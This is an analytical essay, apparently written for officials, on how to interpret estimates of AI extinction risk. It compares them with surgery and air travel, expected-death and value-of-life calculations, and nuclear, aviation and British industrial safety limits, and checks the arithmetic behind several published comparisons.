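Consent can also count against a worldwide halt, which would decide the matter for everyone too, including a person with a terminal illness who would gladly take a 10% risk for the chance of a cure. Most flights have no passengers with so much to gain by arriving, and this is the largest difference between the two cases.

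### When a 10% risk is worth taking

Write p for the probability of a crash, b for what arriving is worth to the passenger compared with staying at home, and L for what she loses by dying. Boarding gives her a chance of 1 − p of gaining b and a chance of p of losing L. If she cares only about expected value, she should board when

(1 − p)b > pL

and solving for p gives

p < b/(b + L)

Suppose a passenger values the trip at $1,000 and her life at $10 million. Her break-even risk of death is then about 1 in 10,000. A 10% risk is a thousand times that, and the running example's 5% is five hundred times. For a 10% risk to be acceptable, arriving would have to be worth a ninth as much to her as the rest of her life, or a nineteenth for a 5% risk. No ordinary journey is worth that much, so the comparison feels decisive, and disputes over the exact survey figure hardly affect it.

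For someone with 40 years left who values every year equally, though, a nineteenth of her remaining life is only a little over two years. She should accept a 5% risk of immediate death in exchange for anything that would add that much to her life if it went well. For a 10% risk, it would have to add about four and a half years. If advanced AI could cure cancer and heart disease, it might add that much, and it would then be acceptable under the same rule that forbids boarding the aircraft.

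The passenger's answer also depends on what happens if she stays behind. Up to now she has been safe at home. Imagine instead a patient who will die with probability q unless she has an operation, and who will recover if she survives it. She lives with probability 1 − p if she has the operation and 1 − q if she doesn't, so she should accept whenever p is below q. If her illness has a 50% chance of killing her, a 10% risk on the operating table is an easy choice. The two rules are special cases of one:

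p < (b + qL)/(b + L)

Almost no risk is acceptable at the airport, because q is close to zero and b is small, so accepting a 10% risk there would be absurd. The same risk can be sensible in the hospital, where q is large.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to extinction risk, argues that surgery is a better comparison for AI than boarding an aircraft. His paper compares humanity with a patient who has advanced heart disease and must decide whether to have bypass surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might bring about that improvement.

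His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, about 0.07% a year, and so live around 1,400 more years on average. (By coincidence, 0.07% is also the yearly risk of extinction in the running example.) Launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below 97%. This is the passenger's rule with b = 1,360 years and L = 40 years.

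Much of that 97% comes from the 1,400 years, but more cautious assumptions still give a limit well above 5%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the limit would be 33%. People may also care less about the distant future. If the gain were still 1,400 years but later years were discounted at 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit would be about 44% for a choice between launching now and never launching. Every estimate considered modest in this debate is below all of these limits.

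An official is unlikely to face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also models delay. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In his models the best delay is usually short, with none if the risk starts low and typically a few years if it starts higher. Although he argues for accepting the risk, he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers will learn most once they have the actual system to test.

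The models probably make short delays look more harmful than they are. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, to get an average of 40 remaining years. But the actual death rate is only about 0.75% a year (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. If all that matters is living long enough to benefit, and the risk of extinction is 5%, a year's delay would have to cut that risk to about 2.6% to be worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate, but only to about 4.3% at the actual rate.

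### Replies to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects most strongly that Bostrom's paper considers only people who are alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, and Bostrom says he has adopted it and left the alternative, which also counts possible future generations, for later work. Haggstrom regards this as a form of deniability, because Bostrom can recommend speed and, if anyone objects, answer that he was only calculating where one assumption leads.

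The argument depends mostly on this assumption. Heart disease is a good model for each individual, since every one of us has a fatal condition, but a poor one for humanity, which has outlived all its past members and could go on doing so. Over the next century, q is close to 100% for a person but may be only a few percent for the species. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median estimates of extinction by 2100 were 6% from all causes and 3% from AI, which leaves about 3% for everything else. Someone who wants only for humanity to survive until 2100 should refuse an operation that carries a 5% risk of extinction and removes a 3% risk. Bostrom himself notes that his 2003 work showed even very long delays can be best on a view that includes future generations, if the delays make extinction less likely.

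Haggstrom's other objections concern the patient's wishes. He expects that an average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom's model measures what would be good for people, assuming they want long and pleasant lives, but Haggstrom thinks most people want other things too, such as a future for those who come after them. He adds that the paper doesn't mention consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and Haggstrom would require at least the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

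On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* disagreed about how openly Bostrom had stated the paper's limits. One complained that the paper states the surgery analogy as plain fact when it holds only under unusual assumptions, which should have come up front. Someone replied by asking how the paper could be more up front than in its title, which ends "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". In a preface to the forum version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that other important factors bear on which timeline would be best all things considered. Short summaries can easily omit such qualifications. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, introduces the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445* as the idea that if superintelligence can improve human health, it is worth pursuing despite a non-zero chance that it kills the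 species.

Giansiracusa's objection to the aircraft comparison also applies to Bostrom's comparison with surgery. Surgeons know the death rate for bypass operations because they have performed many. Nobody has developed superintelligence before, so the 10% chance of dying and the 1,400 years of life afterwards are both guesses. Bostrom's analogy also leaves out treatments that might work without superintelligence, although he accepts that if effective anti-ageing therapies arrived first, the best date to launch superintelligence could be much later.

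### What the passenger's refusal proves

The aircraft comparison rebuts a common argument for inaction, that a disaster with a 5% or 10% chance will probably not happen. A plane with those odds of crashing would probably land safely, but a passenger would still be right not to board. To conclude that humanity should refuse AI, an official must also assume that AI's benefits are worth little and that going without it is safe. Bostrom rejects both assumptions when considering the interests of people now alive, and neither survey data nor the comparison with aviation can show that he is wrong.

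The comparison better supports Harari and colleagues' request for time. If a passenger badly needs to reach her destination but hears that half the engineers are worried, she will want them to keep the plane on the ground while they look for the fault. How long she should wait depends on how quickly they can make the plane safer, and the 10% figure doesn't measure that.

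## What do expected deaths show, and what do they hide?

An air passenger has one flight to decide about, but a government has to weigh the risk from AI against everything else that might kill its citizens. Expected deaths put those risks in a common unit. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so the running example comes to

0.05 × 8.2 billion = 410 million expected deaths

by 2100. At the constant yearly risk of 0.07%, that is about 5.7 million a year.

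Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The Star (2026) reports a higher estimate of 1.34 million for 2023, from the Global Burden of Disease study. The running example's expected annual toll is therefore four to five times the road toll. But this ratio depends on whose probability is used. The superforecasters' 0.38% gives about 400,000 expected deaths a year, roughly a third of the road toll. The two tolls are equal at a probability of about 1% by 2100.

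The comparison assumes that everyone dies, but the 5% in the AI Impacts survey also covered disempowerment, which adds nothing to a death toll. It also assumes that the risk and the population stay the same every year. If extinction came in 2090, most of the dead would be people who haven't been born yet, and many people alive today would already have died of other causes. Finally, the comparison puts a belief about a risk alongside a count of deaths. Officials can be confident that more than a million people will die on the roads next year, but the most likely number of deaths from AI-caused extinction next year is zero.

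A larger expected death toll from AI doesn't show that money is better spent on reducing AI risk than on road safety. WHO reports that the rate of road deaths fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, although the world added more than a billion vehicles. Governments evidently know some ways to prevent these deaths. To make the comparison, they would first need to estimate how much a given AI measure lowers the probability of catastrophe.

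### Putting a price on a smaller risk

Cost-benefit analysis measures both deaths and costs in money. Economists convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The VSL is then $14.2 million, which is not a price on any particular person's life.

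*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley, 2023) describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Economists can ask people what they would pay, or observe what they do, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. US agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. The current official American value is $14.2 million, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes.

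Now suppose a programme would cut the risk to 340 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points, from 5% to 4.9% in the running example:

340 million × 0.001 = 340,000 expected lives

340,000 × $14.2 million ≈ $4.8 trillion

That is $14,200 per American, and the programme would pass the test if it cost less than that. The sum leaves out most of the people the programme would protect. The same cut would save 8.2 million expected lives worldwide, only about 4% of them American. Shulman and Thornley point out that a measure can therefore be too expensive for one country but worthwhile for several that share the cost.

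The $4.8 trillion estimate also depends on the benefit arriving immediately. US agencies usually discount future benefits by 2% to 7% a year. If the programme's only effect were to prevent an extinction in 2100, the benefit would be worth about $540 billion at 3% and about $32 billion at 7%. An official given the $4.8 trillion figure should ask when the catastrophe would occur, because the date can change the estimate a hundredfold.

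An analyst also can't scale the method up to the whole 5%. That would value removing the risk at $710,000 per American, or $241 trillion in all, about eight times what the US economy produces in a year. The VSL comes from choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, and most people who would pay $1,420 to avoid one of those don't have $710,000 to avoid a risk five hundred times as large.

### What the economists conclude

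Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They consider a package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They think it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since five billion is five-ninths of the nine billion people they allow for, the package would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. This is fewer than in the calculation above mostly because they don't assume that everyone dies.

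They then make their estimate of the benefit as low as they reasonably can. They use the lowest value in the Transportation Department's 2021 range, $7 million, apply a 7% discount rate, and assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end. The benefit still comes to $646 billion. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, and more typical values for the other inputs, the benefit is over twenty times the cost.

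The 0.1-point reduction is the least secure number in the argument. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds consistent with what we know about ours, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the claim easier to picture but gives no independent evidence for it. AI safety and governance might also take up to only $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise, and most of the rest goes on biological threats, so the package could pass the test even if the AI spending did nothing. But on their most cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the decade's risk by only about 1 in 65,000.

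*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers AI alone and accounts for the fact that people can't pay more than they have. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. His baseline risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Because he doesn't know the right values, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different ones. The average best amount was 8.1% of GDP. About two-thirds of the runs justified spending at least 1%, while in a third the best amount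 was zero.

Jones also derives a rule of thumb for when to spend nothing. Let W be the value of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. Let T be the number of years of spending, and let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be the share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would eliminate. The first dollar is worth spending only if

ξ × T × W > 1

At the baseline, a life is worth about 120 years of income after allowing for the ten-year wait, so W is 120 × 1% × 0.5, or 0.6. The left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, and spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side falls to 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero.

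The running example amounts to a 0.7% risk over ten years. In Jones's model, a 0.5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP and a 1% risk justifies 15.8%, so the running example would justify something in between. The superforecasters' estimate amounts to about 0.05% over ten years, and at that level the model justifies no spending. People who accept the same method and value of life can therefore get opposite advice because they start from different probabilities.

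They could also disagree about ξ, because nobody has measured how effective safety spending is. Eight percent of American GDP is over $2 trillion a year, and Jones's model doesn't specify how to spend it. The model also assumes that companies will develop AI. An official can't tell from his result or Shulman and Thornley's whether to slow development, because that decision also requires counting the benefits people lose by waiting.

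The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by a member of Australia's government, draws on Jones but concedes that expected values are hard to apply when nobody can specify the probabilities. It defends cost-benefit analysis, arguing that without it, economists would have no disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

Officials may reject that defence even where the evidence is much better. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the lives that cleaner air saves, arguing that the estimates were too uncertain. Newsday quotes W. Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's system for pricing health risks, calling the resulting value of zero "unprecedented". Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reply in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the agency had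 reported its uncertainty for decades, and that it still counts companies' costs, which are uncertain too. Their reply is good and also applies to AI, because leaving an uncertain benefit out of an analysis in effect values it at zero. But decades of research link air pollution to early death, and an official who won't price those deaths is unlikely to price deaths estimated from a survey of researchers' beliefs.

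### The car-crash comparison of 2016

The Global Priorities Project's comparison of extinction with car crashes shows how a number can lose its qualifications as people repeat it. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. A full-page quotation in the report then called the figure an "estimate" and said the comparison held if the figure was correct. The Atlantic centred an article on the comparison on 29 April and, as Sandman recounts, left out that condition.

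Other outlets repeated the claim, including Fortune on 4 May (Geier 2016, *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*). Geier converted the yearly risk of 1 in 9,395 to a lifetime risk of 1 in 120, which is right for a life of 78 years, but wrote it as 1.2% instead of 0.8%.

The Stern Review used its 0.1% for a different purpose. It saw no ethical reason to care less about people merely because they will live later, but it accepted one reason to give future welfare slightly less weight: there may be nobody around to enjoy it. The 0.1% represented that possibility in the Review's model.

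A critic on Tumblr pointed out the misuse. The group accepted the criticism in a correction that linked to it, and also got The Atlantic to amend its article. In its correction note, the magazine described the assumption as a ".01 chance", which is ten times too high.

Sandman thinks the group did as much as anyone could reasonably expect, and that its main point still holds. People take precautions against car crashes even though a crash is unlikely, so they could do the same for extinction. That modest point does hold, but the claim that extinction is more likely than a car crash fails because it depended entirely on the 0.1% figure.

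*Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article* (2016) goes further, arguing that the 0.1% should be about 0.02%, partly because the danger would start low and build up, and partly because people don't live for another hundred years. The first reason is fair if the risk is rising. The second is a mistake if the risks of extinction and car crashes are both yearly rates, since a shorter life reduces exposure to both equally. The article's stronger objection is that people who die in an extinction event can no longer die of anything else, so an analyst can't just add extinction to the existing causes of death.

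The habit continued after the correction. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed the methods researchers use to quantify existential risks and found that the field still frequently cited figures from poor applications of those methods when sounder ones were available. Shulman and Thornley also make a car-crash comparison, putting an American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade at 1%, "about 10 times" the risk of dying in a car accident. (With the 41,000 road deaths a year they cite, it is closer to eight.) Their comparison is better than the 2016 one because it uses real estimates of the risk, which they attribute to the philosopher Toby Ord, but it still compares one person's subjective probabilities with a count of actual deaths.

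### One disaster or many deaths

In the running example, AI either kills everyone or kills nobody in this way. The 410 million expected deaths are a probability-weighted average of those two outcomes and match neither. A certain loss of 410 million people would have the same expected toll, as would a 50% chance of losing 820 million.

Sandman expects the public to tolerate a hazard that causes fifty scattered deaths a year, but not one with a 10% chance of destroying a neighbourhood within a decade, although the expected tolls are equal. This need not be irrational, because it is unfair to concentrate so much risk on so few people. Someone in the threatened neighbourhood faces a risk of about 1% a year, while an average American faces a risk from the scattered hazard of about 1 in 6 million a year.

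That reason doesn't carry over to extinction, where everyone bears the same 5% risk. If 410 million people were certain to die and nobody knew which, each person's chance of dying would also be about 5%, so a purely selfish person would have no reason to prefer either case. But 410 million deaths would leave almost 7.8 billion people to mourn and rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody. The Australian Treasury lecture distinguishes extinction from even the worst depression or war on the grounds that no recovery would follow. Anyone who cares about this difference will think 410 million expected deaths understates the danger.

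How many people care about the difference between extinction and near-extinction depends on what they have been thinking about. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

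But the gamble also offers a 95% chance that nobody dies, and an official might reasonably prefer it to the certain loss of 410 million people. Expected deaths can't help the official choose between the two, because the calculation treats them as equal.

A government can use deaths that occur every year to judge whether its policies are working. It can't judge a policy for preventing extinction this way, because the annual toll will be zero until extinction happens, whether the policy is excellent or useless.

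### Numbers too large to feel

Advocates use death tolls partly because they expect people to feel more about 410 million deaths than about "5%". Slovic's work on psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less about each death as the number grows, suggests they may be wrong. In a 1997 study he wrote with David Fetherstonhaugh and others, people valued a programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In another experiment in the study, people said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save from a disease to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

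Statistics can reduce the effect of a sympathetic story. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38 to charity. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

None of these experiments concerned extinction, but the refugee study suggests a difficulty for AI policy. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves 8.2 million expected lives out of 8.2 billion, and people who respond to proportions will see a programme that saves one person in a thousand. An advocate could just as accurately describe the same cut as a fiftieth of the whole risk, which sounds larger.

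Sandman, who thinks the perceived seriousness of a risk depends mainly on outrage, reached a similar view from four decades of advising clients. He writes that teaching people statistics "will do shockingly little good", and he calls the belief that it would help the fundamental error of the 2016 report. Psychic numbing is a weaker objection to cost-benefit analysis, since a spreadsheet handles 410 million as accurately as 41. But it matters again when a person has to decide whether to act on the result. How sensitive officials are to the scale of a programme's effects is a separate empirical question.

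### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have another worry about multiplying small probabilities by enormous stakes. In Bostrom's version of a problem that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, so the mugger raises the reward until its expected value exceeds what is in the wallet. Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands it over. If a large enough promise can outweigh any doubt, people will end up acting on the least believable claims.

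The charge is weak against the 5%. Nobody thinks it foolish to insure a house that has a 1 in 20 chance of burning down, and the VSL is based on what people pay to avoid risks hundreds of times smaller. The charge is stronger when the stakes include everyone who might ever live. The Australian lecture mentions an estimate of a billion billion future people for each of the roughly 100 billion who have lived so far. On that estimate, an action with a 1 in 100 billion billion chance of preventing extinction would save a billion expected lives, and governments would have to put it ahead of almost everything else they do.

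Shulman and Thornley recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis partly because they think the argument from future generations "overshoots". It would justify imposing extreme costs on people today for minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. If only people now alive count, the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is limited, so a small enough probability does not justify spending. This is why Jones's model can recommend spending nothing. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) instead counts all generations equally in its main model, on a scale of a million years and with no discounting, so it is much more exposed to this objection.

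A ceiling doesn't remove the problem altogether, because even when the probability of catastrophe is 5%, the probability that a particular measure prevents it can be tiny. Suppose someone asks for a $1 million grant and says it will lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. That would save 8.2 expected lives at about $122,000 each, far below a VSL of $14.2 million. But nobody could distinguish a reduction that small from no reduction, or from a slight increase. An official can take the 5% seriously and still reject the application for lack of evidence that the grant would lower the risk.

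## How do AI risk estimates compare with nuclear and aviation safety limits?

Regulators limit how often reactors and airliners may fail. An advocate can divide an AI risk estimate by one of these limits and tell a minister by what factor the AI risk exceeds it, instead of arguing about whether 5% is a lot. The running example's yearly risk of 0.07% is about 7 times one of these limits and about 700,000 times another. The minister needs to know which limit the advocate chose and what it measures to interpret such a multiple.

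### What the limits cover

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses limits per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year. Serious core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave, less than once in 100,000. A 1986 guideline for large releases of any kind sets a stricter limit of one in a million, even though it covers a broader category. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, says staff found this limit far stricter than the agency's health goals required. Staff also couldn't agree on a practical definition of a large release, and gave up trying to define one in 1993.

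The commission uses these figures as benchmarks for judging its own regulations. It does not make them conditions for getting a licence, because it decided in 1990 that estimates of reactor risk were too uncertain for that. Core damage also does not necessarily kill anyone. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted much of a reactor's core but caused no immediate deaths.

The usual safety limit in aviation is one in a billion flight hours for each "catastrophic failure condition", a fault or combination of faults that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people. The limit comes from guidance for aircraft manufacturers, most recently *System Design and Analysis* (2024) from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it is derived from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all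 of an aircraft's systems together. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so each gets a hundredth of the total. The limit leaves out most human error because the FAA doesn't think anyone can yet put useful numbers on mistakes by crews and mechanics.

Airlines' actual record is worse than one in a billion. According to AIN's *ICAO Flags Safety Risks as Traffic Sets Record* (2025), the UN's aviation agency counted ten fatal accidents among more than 37 million scheduled departures in 2024, or about one per 3.7 million departures.

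Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sets limits on an individual's yearly risk of death. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE also has a separate limit for disasters, under which the yearly probability of an accident that kills 50 or more people at one industrial site should not exceed 1 in 5,000.

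The last column of this table divides the running example's risk by each limit, after converting that risk to an hourly figure for the aviation rows.

| Limit | Frequency | Unit | Harm | Running example ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year | Severe damage to the core, perhaps no deaths | 7 |
| NRC, large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Reactor-year | Radiation reaches people before they can leave | 70 |
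| NRC, large release | 1 in 1 million | Reactor-year | Major release of radioactive material | 700 |
| FAA, one failure condition | 1 in 1 billion | Flight hour | Loss of an aircraft, multiple deaths | 80 |
| Aviation goal, all systems | 1 in 10 million | Flight hour | One accident | 0.8 |
| HSE, member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Year | One person's death | 7 |
| HSE, industrial disaster | 1 in 5,000 | Year, per site | 50 or more deaths | 3.5 |

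Per hour, the running example's risk is slightly below the aviation goal for all systems. Someone who spent a year in the air, on aircraft that only just met that goal, would face about a 0.09% chance of an accident caused by equipment, compared with 0.07% in the running example. Actual passengers face a much lower annual risk because they fly only a few hours a year, whereas everyone is exposed to the risk from AI all year.

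The nuclear comparison also depends on whether the limit is applied to one reactor or to all of them. The world has roughly 440 reactors. If each one exactly met the core damage benchmark, there would be an accident somewhere about every 23 years, or a 4.4% chance each year. An advocate can therefore say that the yearly AI risk in the running example is seven times the limit for one reactor, and a sceptic can reply that it is less than a sixtieth of what the same limit would allow for all the world's reactors together. Both calculations are correct, but they compare extinction with an accident that might kill nobody.

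HSE's limits for individuals at least concern deaths. The running example gives each person a risk of 1 in 1,440 a year, which is unacceptable for the public but would be within the limit for workers. The superforecasters' estimate, about 1 in 20,500 a year, is in the tolerable band even for the public. But these limits are the same whether a hazard would kill one person or everyone, so an advocate comparing AI with other hazards also has to account for the size of the disaster.

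### Russell's calculation

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, compared AI risk with nuclear risk in a late 2025 interview with the journalist Damian Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He said that if we accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion, because extinction is much worse. He concluded that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

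This implies that he puts the risk from AI at about 0.1% a year, or about 7% by 2100 if it stays constant. That is lower than the 10% to 25% from company leaders that Whitworth lists just before it, though those figures have no time frame. The running example comes out at 70,000 to 700,000 times too dangerous, almost the same as Russell's answer.

His starting point of 1 in ten million is much stricter than American practice. It is a thousandth of the NRC's benchmark for core damage and a tenth of its guideline for a large release. If he had started from the core damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000 and tightened it by the same factors of 10 and 100, the limit for extinction would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The running example would exceed that limit by 70 to 700 times, so AI would still be too dangerous, but the headline multiple would be a thousand times smaller.

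Real reactors haven't come close to one in ten million either. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five of their cores have melted (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, which is 2.5 times the NRC's benchmark and 2,500 times Russell's limit. By his standard, nuclear power has also been far too dangerous to allow. In his defence, the NRC reports that the estimated risks of new designs are at least ten times lower than those of reactors now operating, and a government setting a limit for a new technology has no reason to base it on the record of the oldest reactors.

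His second step is much more lenient than the first. He makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. A UN-backed study in 2005 estimated that Chernobyl, the worst meltdown so far, would eventually kill up to 4,000 people, and extinction would kill about two million times as many. Tightening his meltdown limit in proportion to the number of deaths would give an extinction limit of about 1 in 20 trillion a year.

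Russell gives no rule for either step, so his multiple is best read as his own judgement of how safe AI should be, expressed in nuclear terms. In early 2026, he also asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. An official could agree to do that and still settle on a very different number from his.

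### Five Dreamliners a day

In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Michael Noetel (2026) reports that 94% of respondents in a survey of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He writes that expert forecasters consider AI at least 4,000 times riskier than that, and that AI experts put the multiple at 30,000. He compares the lower figure to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day. *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), a notice from his employer, the University of Queensland, repeats both multiples.

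Noetel's article cites about 150 deaths a year from commercial flights and a range of 2% to 12% for catastrophic AI risk by 2100, but it doesn't show how he got from these to 4,000. The range matches the superforecasters' and AI experts' median forecasts, in the 2022 tournament, of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The same superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction, which leaves about 1.62% for a catastrophe that some people survive. Suppose extinction kills all 8.2 billion people and the smaller catastrophe kills a tenth of them. Then

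0.0038 × 8.2 billion + 0.0162 × 820 million ≈ 44 million expected deaths

Over 75 years, that is about 593,000 deaths a year, or 3,950 times 150. The AI experts' estimates of 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe give about 4.3 million deaths a year, or 28,000 times 150. Both results are close to the published multiples, so Noetel's team probably used a similar calculation.

The Dreamliners roughly fit as well. A toll of 593,000 a year is about 1,600 a day, which would fill five aircraft with 325 people each. (The article makes this one crash every four hours, but five a day is one every 4.8 hours.)

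The number of aviation deaths is the weakest input because it varies so much from year to year. AIN gives 72 for 2023 and 296 for 2024. The multiple would be about 8,200 using the 2023 figure and about 2,000 using the 2024 figure, although the underlying risk of flying didn't quadruple in a year.

A more serious problem is that the calculation compares two death tolls, while the survey asked about safety standards. If airlines carried ten times as many passengers just as safely, about 1,500 people would die each year and AI would appear to be only 400 times riskier, even though the risk from AI would be the same.

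It is fairer to compare the risks to one person, because the result doesn't depend on how many other people fly. Noetel gives the chance of dying on a flight as 1 in 30 million. On the superforecasters' figures, each person's chance of being killed by an AI catastrophe is about 1 in 13,800 a year, which equals the risk of taking about 2,200 flights a year, or six a day. In the running example, the risk equals that of taking 57 flights a day. The gap between AI and aviation is still large on this measure.

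Respondents may also not have meant the 94% literally. Noetel reports that half of them wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives. So about half would accept 1% or were at least open to it, though that is a far higher risk than any airline could expose its passengers to. When people are asked only about safety, they ask for the best standard they know of, and some relax it when the question mentions the benefits.

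### Limits that tighten as deaths rise

Some regulators have a formula for what Russell did by judgement. They plot the number of deaths, N, against the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people, and draw a line that the frequency must not cross. As TU Delft's *Safety Standards* explains, the line has a base point, which is the highest acceptable frequency for one death, and a slope. If C is the frequency at the base point and α is the slope, the limit is

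F = C/N^α

A slope of 1 means that an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare, which keeps expected deaths constant. With a slope of 2, it has to be a hundred times as rare. The Netherlands uses a slope of 2 and a base point of 1 in 1,000 for hazardous industrial sites, so its limit is 0.001/N² a year. The Danish EPA (2009) found that several European countries had converged on the same rule in practice.

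HSE gives only one point, the 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths. Extending it to extinction requires an assumption about the slope. With a slope of 1, C is 50/5,000, or 0.01, and for 8.2 billion deaths

0.01/8.2 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹² a year

The Dutch rule gives

0.001/(8.2 billion)² ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻²³ a year

The British limit would allow one extinction in about 820 billion years, roughly sixty times the age of the universe. The Dutch limit is eighty billion times stricter. The risk in the running example exceeds the British limit by a factor of about 570 million and the Dutch limit by a factor of about 47 billion billion.

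Numbers like these are useless for deciding anything. A person who thought the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was one in a million would still find AI about 11,000 times over the British limit, so the test can't separate people who are alarmed from people who think the whole subject is silly. No one could show that any technology met such a limit. Asteroids the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once in 100 million years, which already makes nature some 8,000 times too dangerous. (It also happens to be the looser of Russell's two limits, and "no riskier than asteroids" is a more intelligible standard for AI than anything the formulas produce.)

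HSE's criterion comes from a political judgement about one group of fuel and chemical plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames in Essex. Ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk there was just tolerable. HSE considers the criterion directly applicable only to major industrial sites and doubts that it is valid even for a burst dam. It therefore can't be used to judge how much to fear extinction.

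Choosing a slope is also a value judgement, and governments don't make it consistently. *How safe is safe enough?*, a study of Dutch policy, points out that the Netherlands gives extra weight to large death tolls when regulating industry but gives each death equal weight when deciding how much to spend on flood defences.

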